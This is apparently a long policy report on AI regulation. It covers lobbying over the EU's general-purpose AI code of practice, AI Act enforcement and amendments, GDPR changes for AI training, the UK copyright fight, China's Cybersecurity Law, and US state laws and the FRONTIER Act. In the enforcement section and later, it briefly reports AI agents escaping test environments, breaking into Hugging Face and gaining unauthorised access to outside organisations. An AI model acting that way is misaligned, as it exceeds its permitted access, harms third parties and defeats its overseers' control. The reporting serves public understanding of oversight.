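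The three consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process had commercial ties to developers. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. The last of these tasks gave them the most room to affect the text.

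### What changed between drafts

The investigation's best evidence of influence is a change in how the code treats discrimination. In papers sent to EU governments, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that developers must address to an optional list. The third draft made that change. The draft matches the request closely enough to make influence plausible, but the investigation relies on lobbying papers and interviews, many of them anonymous, and includes no record of why the drafters agreed.

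The third draft also weakened the copyright measures. Instead of carrying out "due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others, developers would only have had to make reasonable efforts to get adequate information about them. In a letter published by the 5Rights Foundation as *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil society participants objected that the drafters had moved risks to fundamental rights, and risks involving child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, into a voluntary appendix.

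Developers also had leverage because the code would have been of little use if none of them signed it. Meta's head of global policy, Joel Kaplan, said in February 2025 that the company would not sign (Euronews, 2025), and Google cast doubt on whether it would. Both companies objected that the drafts went beyond the Act. This was a serious legal point, because a voluntary code cannot add duties that legislators left out.

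The US government joined in that April, when its Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to argue against adopting the code in its current form, as Bertuzzi and Whitford first reported in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (2025). The letter is not public, but a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that the Mission called the code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to suspend implementation of the whole Act until it had addressed American concerns, according to The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025). The US was also threatening tariffs over EU digital rules, which gave the request more weight than a comment in a workshop.

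The Commission missed its May 2, 2025 deadline for the code, and an official told Euronews that participants had asked for more time. It published the final version on July 10, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, as planned. The Mission did not get the pause it wanted, although the EU later amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. It is harder to tell whether the letter softened the code, because companies were seeking changes at the same time.

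Campaigners got some of what they wanted. In August 2026 the Commission included threats to fundamental rights among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The other risks were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

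### Who signed, and what signing does

By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the large Chinese developers were not on the list.

A signatory can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission says this means less paperwork and more legal certainty. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act but must show compliance in another way. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider any commitments the company made under the code.

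Signing also gives companies continued access to the regulator through a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently. It first met on January 30, 2026, according to WKO's *AIG Newsletter 16 February 2026* (2026). The European Partnership for Democracy, an advocacy group, complains that Meta can opt out of the code "without consequence". This overlooks the Act's binding duties, although the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

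### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and fine developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29 and describes two sets of requests. One set went to some of the most advanced developers and concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than thirty companies that had not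 published detailed summaries of their training content. Google, Microsoft and Meta had tried in 2023 to remove the disclosure duty behind the second set.

That summer, hundreds of OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, so coverage may depend largely on whether the models involved were already on the market. Microsoft's 2023 request for an exemption concerned the same boundary between pre-release models and those on the market.

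The August requests were about companies' general safety practices, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, though some press reports treated them as a response to the incidents. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission did not send OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents until November 6. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had taken place in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since.

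Virkkunen also told reporters that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, but the Act's recitals allow internal or external testing. Signatories to the code commit to using independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Microsoft had asked legislators to remove independent experts from the Act, and later signed the code that reintroduced them.

The companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but the Commission still learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that the Commission always starts with requests for information and could then open investigations. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, which limits what the Commission can learn by asking them. The Commission is building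 secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself.

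## General digital legislation in the EU, the UK and China

The first amendments to the AI Act took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. They came from the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's simplification package. Legislators took about eight months to amend the Act, after taking more than three years to negotiate and adopt it.

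The UK and China have also dealt with AI in laws about data or cybersecurity. Frontier developers train their models on huge amounts of text and images, much of it personal or under copyright, so a bill on data protection or copyright can affect them as much as a bill on AI. Such bills also involve people with little interest in model safety, such as music publishers and companies that depend on advertising cookies.

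### The case for simplification

The Commission published the package on November 19, 2025. It included the draft regulation amending the AI Act and a second one, the data omnibus, which covered cookies, data sharing, the reporting of cyber incidents and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Both were part of a wider drive to cut administrative burdens by 25 percent, according to WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda* (2025). Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. The package took more than a year to prepare, and during that time businesses complained to officials about overlapping rules and uneven national enforcement, according to the law firm Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus*.

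For AI, the Commission could point to delays in preparing for the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them were late, as were the national bodies that would check some of the systems. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the AI amendments, attribute a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to these delays.

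*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that trade unions, consumer organisations and civil liberties groups called the package the biggest setback ever for digital rights in the EU. Their objection is weaker for the AI rules than for the data rules. Postponing the high-risk rules leaves job applicants without protection for longer, but the postponement ends on a fixed date and nobody disputes that the standards were late. The changes to the GDPR would be permanent, and no missed deadline made them necessary.

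### How the AI amendments moved ahead

Because the AI amendments were in a separate regulation, legislators could pass them without waiting for agreement on cookies. Legislators were in a hurry because, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the high-risk rules would have started to apply on August 2 if the new dates had not become law first. That deadline made the regulation about as close to a must-pass bill as the EU gets.

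The Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees shared responsibility for the proposal. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), the Council settled its position on March 13, 2026, and the Parliament on March 26. Negotiators reached a deal on May 7, and the Parliament approved it on June 16.

They had hoped to finish in late April but disagreed over the product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Products in Section A of the annex, such as medical devices and toys, must meet the Act's own high-risk requirements. Products in Section B follow the law of their own sector, to which the EU is supposed to add AI requirements later. One proposal, summarised in AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, would have moved everything from Section A to Section B, but in the end only machinery moved. As a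 smaller concession to manufacturers of other products, the Commission got the power to switch off particular AI Act duties where a sector's law already gives equivalent protection.

The Parliament and the Council also undid some of the Commission's simplifications and added a ban.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Rules apply once standards and other tools are ready, at most 16 months late | Rules apply from December 2, 2027 |
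| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments and the Commission encourage it; companies lose their duty | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Systems in high-risk fields that their developers consider low-risk | No registration in the EU database | Registration with less information |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From February 2, 2027 | From December 2, 2026 |
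| AI-made sexual abuse material | No new ban | Two new bans, from December 2, 2026 |

The fixed date for stand-alone high-risk systems is December 2, 2027, sixteen months after the original one. This is the longest delay the Commission had offered for these systems, and it applies even if the standards arrive sooner. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028.

The new bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Campaigners against "nudifier" apps won a new prohibition in a law meant to lighten companies' duties. They could do so because the negotiators were already amending the Act and needed to finish quickly.

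### What changed for frontier models

Most of the relief went to companies that make or use high-risk systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the regulation neither suspends nor defers the duties of general-purpose model developers. The compute threshold for systemic risk and the two tiers of duties also did not change.

The omnibus changed who supervises the products that developers build on their own models. Under the original Act, the AI Office could supervise such a product if one company had made both the model and the product. The omnibus makes the Office's authority exclusive and extends it to products built on a model from another company in the same corporate group. If one subsidiary trains a model and another sells a chatbot based on it, the AI Office now supervises both. A hospital that buys the chatbot remains under its national authority. The exceptions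 are mainly for sectors with their own supervisors.

The Office also became the supervisor for AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose periodic penalties. If a national authority asks it to act against a system, it has four months to say whether it will. A large developer may welcome one regulator in place of 27 national ones, but that regulator already examines the company's models, and the company would have less room to exploit differences between regulators. Much will depend on staffing, and the recitals ask the Commission to give the Office enough permanent technical experts without fixing a number or a budget.

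The bans on sexual material also cover some general-purpose image generators. A developer breaks the bans by selling a system intended for such images. It also breaks them if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it. The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse requests and filtering its output. According to the recitals, these measures should match the state of the art, so the standard will change as techniques improve.

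### Personal data for AI training

Frontier developers have more to gain from the data omnibus, which is still under negotiation. Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data. One is consent, but a developer can't realistically ask everyone whose posts appear in its training data. Developers therefore tend to rely on "legitimate interest", which requires them to identify a lawful and specific interest, show that they need the data to pursue it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not override it.

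The Commission proposed a new Article 88c of the GDPR stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest when they need personal data to develop or operate AI. It called this a clarification, with some reason, because the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, had accepted in 2024 that legitimate interest can support AI development in some cases. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) argues that the clause would go further than that opinion, because the legislature would decide in advance that everyone who develops or operates AI has a legitimate interest, whatever the AI is used for. That decision could influence how companies and regulators approach the other two questions in the legal test, which are whether the processing is necessary and whether the individual's rights outweigh the interest.

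The clause changed repeatedly in the Council, where the government holding the six-month presidency drafts the compromises. Cyprus, which then held the presidency, kept the clause in February 2026. By mid-April most governments appeared to oppose it, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported its end. On May 21 a new draft again suggested that AI developers could rely on legitimate interest, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says*. The suggestion appeared only in a recital, which guides interpretation but creates no rule. Ireland took over the presidency in July and moved the clause back into the articles on September 3, as Article 88 bis. The Council included the article in the position it agreed on October 21.

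The Council's version is in some ways wider than the Commission's. It covers the interests of third parties, so a platform could rely on it to license users' posts to a model developer. Like the Commission's version, it covers the "operation" of AI as well as its development, so it applies to the prompts people type and any information in them about other people. The text mentions people's right to object, but critics point out that they already have this right.

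The Council was more cautious than the Commission about changing the definition of personal data. The Commission had wanted to narrow it so that more pseudonymised records, in which a code replaces a person's name, would fall outside the GDPR. The Council kept the existing definition and added an Article 25a on when such records count as personal. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) traces the article to a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The same record can be personal data for a company that holds the key to the codes but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone.

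The privacy group noyb and its founder, the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, call the Council's position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relays noyb's account, says that AI companies would be presumed to have an overriding interest. This overstates the text, because a company would still have to pass the second and third steps. Schrems has a stronger objection to a rule for one technology regardless of purpose. Personalised advertising, for example, might become easier to justify if a company used AI to do it. Under the GDPR's recitals, protection should be technologically neutral. A special clause for AI also makes the law longer, although the package is meant to simplify it.

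Critics also doubt that European companies would benefit much, since few have as much data or capital as their American competitors. Noyb adds that the Commission's fast-track procedure left out an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and that the EU's data protection experts were not directly involved. The Commission had presented the data omnibus to a Council group on simplification, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Privacy specialists might have drafted a different text, as environment and trade ministries did in the talks on plant genetic resources.

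It is hard to tell from the final vote what governments thought of the AI clause, because the package was broad enough that a government could vote against it over another issue, such as cookie banners. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while The Paypers lists Germany among its supporters. The German objections that Rudl describes were about cookies. Germany wanted an advance study of how the cookie changes would affect business, and thought websites should have to wait three months, not four, before asking users for consent again. Late in the talks, Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* listed the three subjects in its title as the main open issues and did not mention AI training.

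The Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, after which negotiations between the institutions can begin. Most members of the centre-right European People's Party have favoured looser digital rules, by noyb's account, while the centre-left wants to keep the current law and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the changes. If the clause survives, opponents could challenge it in the Court of Justice, which has struck down EU laws on privacy grounds before.

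### Copyright in the UK's data bill

The British government introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill in the House of Lords in October 2024 to help businesses and public services make better use of data. The bill was not about AI training, but the government had no AI bill before Parliament, and musicians, writers and publishers wanted to know which of their works AI developers were using. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the Lords, proposed adding a transparency duty for developers. She said that artists would otherwise "build AI for free with our work, and then rent it back".

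The Lords accepted her amendment, but the government removed it in a Commons committee in March 2025. The two chambers then sent the bill back and forth, a process known as ping-pong.

| Date in 2025 | Chamber | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 7 | Commons | Rejects the transparency duty, 287 to 88 |
| May 12 | Lords | Restores it, 272 to 125 |
| May 19 | Lords | Passes a reworded version, 287 to 118 |
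| May 22 | Commons | Rejects the reworded version |
| June 2 | Lords | Asks instead for a draft bill on AI and copyright |
| June 4 | Lords | Insists on the draft bill |
| June 11 | Both | Agree on the bill without either demand |

Ministers argued that they should first finish a separate consultation on copyright and AI, and that they did not want to legislate in a "piecemeal" way, according to Decision Marketing's *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright*. They could also rely on the Commons' claim to control public money. By convention, the Lords give way if the Commons rejects an amendment because it would cost money. The Commons rejected the amendment for that reason in May, saying the government might have to pay for enforcement. Kidron then removed the specific enforcement requirements and changed "must" to "may", as the publishers' association PPA explained (2025).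 The Commons rejected the new version too, and gave public spending as its only reason, according to the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025).

In her last proposal, amendment 49F, she asked only for a draft bill on transparency, due within three months of a government report on AI and copyright. By then the Lords risked "double insistence", in which each chamber sticks to its position and the whole bill fails. In the June 4 debate, which Parallel Parliament's *Commons Reason* (2025) reproduces, the minister told peers that they would be sacrificing new offences covering sexual deepfakes and help for bereaved parents who want their children's data.

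The wish to save the main bill usually helps a rider, but it worked against this one. The Lords are unelected, and few wanted to destroy a bill they otherwise supported.

The UK government had already promised an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyrighted works in AI. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Parliamentary ping-pong on DUAB continues*, it agreed to deliver both within nine months instead of twelve and to make a progress statement in the meantime. It also agreed that the report would discuss models trained overseas and who should enforce any rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which does not require developers to disclose anything, became law on June 19, 2025, so both documents were due in March 2026.

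Copyright holders did better in the EU than in the UK, partly because of legislative procedure. In the EU, the duty to summarise training content was one of many terms in a negotiation over AI, so its supporters could offer concessions on other terms in return. Kidron's supporters could only threaten to delay or kill a bill about something else. The British government also controlled the Commons and did not want to commit itself on copyright.

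### An AI article in China's Cybersecurity Law

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, listed a draft comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 plan omitted the draft and referred only to legislative work for the healthy development of AI. On October 28, 2025, the Standing Committee of the national legislature adopted an amendment to the 2016 Cybersecurity Law, with effect from January 1, 2026. Early drafts of the amendment dealt mostly with penalties, and an article on AI first appeared at the second reading that October.

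The new Article 20 of China's Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI research and algorithm development, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets no compute threshold, reporting deadline or specific duty for developers. Much of it is closer to industrial policy than to security, but its place in the Cybersecurity Law brings AI within the remit of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

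There was no public contest like Kidron's. Chinese agencies and legislators negotiate mostly in private, so outsiders cannot tell who asked for the article or what others wanted instead.

The amendment's practical effect may come from its other provisions, which raised some fines for security failures to as much as 10 million yuan. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration issued with six other agencies, set few penalties of their own. They refer instead to existing statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law, so higher penalties in a general law can also apply to breaches of the AI rules without any change to those rules. Article 20 also gives agencies a statutory basis for further rules on AI safety, which they can issue without waiting for the comprehensive law.

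## AI-specific laws in US states and AI bills in Congress

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws on how developers must manage the risks of frontier models. Congress has passed nothing comparable. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills of all kinds in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, reported by Broadband Breakfast.

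State bills face fewer obstacles than federal ones. California's legislature passes most bills by simple majority, without the US Senate's 60-vote requirement, and Democrats control both chambers and the governor's office in all three states. The main remaining obstacle is the governor, who can veto a bill or demand changes before signing it. A developer that sells one model across the country may find it easier to follow a large state's rules everywhere than to make an exception for that state, so a single state can affect the whole industry.

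### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to be able to shut their models down and undergo a yearly outside audit.

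Early drafts of the bill would also have created a new state agency for frontier models and allowed the attorney general to sue a careless developer before any harm occurred. That July, Anthropic asked legislators to remove both provisions. They dropped the agency and narrowed the power to sue. OpenAI still opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set rules on frontier risks because they concern national security.

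California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it applied to the largest and most expensive models even if they weren't used in risky settings, but not to smaller models that might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed Senator Scott Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53, which has the same compute threshold, so the threshold alone cannot explain the veto.

The bigger difference is in what the two bills required. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not require developers to prevent catastrophes. A developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it complies with the law, though rivals, journalists and legislators can compare that framework with others.

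Legislators also removed provisions from SB 53 before the final vote, including a requirement in the July 2025 version for yearly outside audits starting in 2030. Business groups opposed the bill, but it is unclear whose request led legislators to drop the audits. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had made similar commitments to the federal government or under the EU's code of practice. The final law has a much narrower version, which lets the state accept equivalent federal incident reporting in place of its own.

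### New York, Illinois and the question of audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that brought it close to SB 53. New York governors often secure such changes through "chapter amendments", a separate bill that the legislature promises to pass after the governor signs the first one. This lets the governor renegotiate a bill in private after both chambers have passed it, and gives companies that lost in the legislature another chance to change it. The amendments to the RAISE Act removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

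Illinois legislators followed in 2026 with SB 315, which requires the outside audits that California had dropped. The table compares the four bills. Its entries for the three enacted laws are based partly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| Bill | Who is covered | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audits | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
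| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes; be able to shut models down | 72 hours | Yearly | 10% of a model's computing cost; 30% for repeat violations | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; protect whistleblowers | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
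| New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; file ownership details with the state | 72 hours | None | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in the RAISE Act, plus whistleblower protections | 72 hours | Required | $3 million for repeat violations | Signed in 2026 |

The three enacted laws have similar definitions and structures. At least for frontier models, this weakens one common argument for federal preemption, that developers face a patchwork of incompatible rules. A developer can write one safety framework for all three states. Only Illinois requires an audit, and reporting incidents within 72 hours would meet every state's deadline.

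California returned to auditing in 2026 with two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could have used a certificate as a defence in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a proposal to make AI auditors enrol with a state agency, where the public could report misconduct. Virginia's legislators also considered licensing auditors but settled for a study.

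### Colorado's retreat and Utah's withdrawn bill

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was broader than any of these laws but was not about frontier models. It applied to AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and required their developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis had doubts when he signed it and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. In 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026.

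Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged the law in court. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. The lawsuits may have hurried the legislators, but Polis had wanted a weaker law from the start.

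Utah's frontier AI bill, HB 286, cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast reports that on February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in a primary that June and plans to reintroduce it, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

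### From the discussion draft to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, took most of its frontier rules from the states. It would have made those rules federal and, for three years, blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum, the block could displace all three state frontier laws. Trahan's office, cited in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, said it would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

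Two technology trade groups supported the draft. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticised the preemption clause. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". On June 16, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year preemption of state laws.

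The sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. In *What They're Saying*, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes it as a revision of the "Commerce-focused portions" of the draft. It omits the draft's sections on jobs, education and fraud, as well as its whistleblower protections. Because the bill covers fewer subjects, the House sent it to only two committees (Energy and Commerce, and Science), according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

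The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

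Spending is a better measure of frontier work than revenue alone. The June draft used only revenue, which had to exceed $500 million a year. A start-up that raises $2 billion and earns $60 million over three years would count as large under the FRONTIER Act but not under the draft or SB 53. But the Act requires a company to pass both a spending test and a revenue test, so a laboratory that spent the same $2 billion and sold nothing would have only the basic duties. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even if better training methods made dangerous models possible with less computing.

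The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they do. Very large developers would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough and report at least every six months. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a hypothetical model with expected benefits of $40 billion would pass if it had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion, but fail if the chance were 5 percent, an expected loss of $50 billion. Auditors have no reliable way to estimate such probabilities, so much would depend on the methods that the government approves when it licenses verification organisations.

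The bill protects these licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless someone proves wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This might persuade more firms to enter a risky business, but a careless verifier would have little to fear beyond losing its licence.

### Which office would regulate

The June draft would have given most federal powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests models for developers who volunteer. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft would have established CAISI in law, with $100 million a year for three years. CAISI would have licensed the auditors and received incident reports.

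The FRONTIER Act gives these tasks, and the power to write the detailed rules, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and does not mention CAISI. The White House could resist this change. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House's March 2026 plan for AI legislation opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly. The White House might still accept an official inside an existing department who deals only with frontier models.

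The commerce secretary could order a developer to stop developing, releasing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed if the secretary found that the danger remained. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones up to ten years in prison. Because orders could cover development and internal use, the government could act before a model reached the market. Lawyers disagree about how far the EU's AI Act applies at that stage.

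The bill would also make this procedure the only one that any federal official, including the president, could use to restrict a model on those grounds. Developers would know which office could restrict their models and which court could review the order. But if the commerce secretary were reluctant to act, no other federal official could use a different law to restrict the model on those grounds.

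### What section 9(b) would displace

Section 9(b) of the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place state laws that protect minors, laws that apply to every kind of business, and rules for those who use AI systems. California's requirement to summarise training data would probably survive because it does not concern catastrophic risk.

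The bill does not define "new", so a court might let existing state laws stand and block only later ones. The sponsors meant the section to block existing laws too, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of its targets.

The FRONTIER Act blocks fewer state laws than the June draft, but it blocks them permanently. The draft's block would have expired after three years, and Congress would then have had to decide again. Some objections still address the June draft, including Fiefia's remark to a panel on December 1 that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

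Section 9(b) blocks some state incident-reporting rules that the federal rules would not replace. The federal duty to report incidents applies only to developers above 10^26 operations, but the ban on state reporting rules covers incidents involving "an AI model" of any size. A state could not make a smaller developer report the theft of its model, even though federal law would not require a report.

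The timing creates another gap. Section 9 would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have at least a year to publish their first federal safety framework, and the government would have 180 days to set up its reporting system. In the meantime, developers could be free of both state and federal duties. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing and supports the bill, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready.

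Several safety advocates praised the revision, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Trahan's office chose which comments to publish, but some of the people it quoted also listed flaws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, was more reserved in its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, supported the bill by citing an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week.

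### Trahan's turn to a floor

When the bill was introduced, Trahan praised it for giving developers "a single, clear national standard". Her outline of November 19, sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, would let states go beyond that standard. She has not explained the timing, but the election reduced her need for Republican support. The bill could not advance in a Republican House without that support, and preemption was one of the conditions. From January, Democrats will be able to pass the bill in the House without Republican votes.

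For example, California gives developers 15 days to report incidents, and New York gives them 72 hours, the same as the FRONTIER Act. Under the July text, neither state could enforce its own deadline, though their attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue under the federal law. If the federal law instead set a floor, its 72-hour deadline would replace California's 15-day one, but New York's rule would remain. If New York later shortened its deadline to 24 hours, developers would have to meet it.

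Some comparisons would be harder. Suppose a state required reports within 48 hours, but only when someone had been hurt. Its rule would be faster than the federal one but cover fewer incidents. A court could reach different answers about which law is more protective depending on whether it compared them clause by clause or as a whole. Nobody can tell how Trahan would settle this until the full text appears.

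Industry wants one rule for the whole country. At the December 1 panel, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective and that the question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it gives little idea of what replacing a few frontier laws would save.

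EPIC's director, Alan Butler, replied that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. States would then have little reason to add their own, and companies would get something close to one standard without a federal bar on stricter state laws. This depends on Congress keeping up with the states, since a state can amend its law within a year and Congress may take many years.

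Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's new version would also require audits and disclosures when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The bill will lapse with the current Congress in January, so she would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to pass a bill, and President Trump could veto whatever passes. A floor may be easier to get through the House than past the Senate and the president.

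### Whether Congress should have an AI committee

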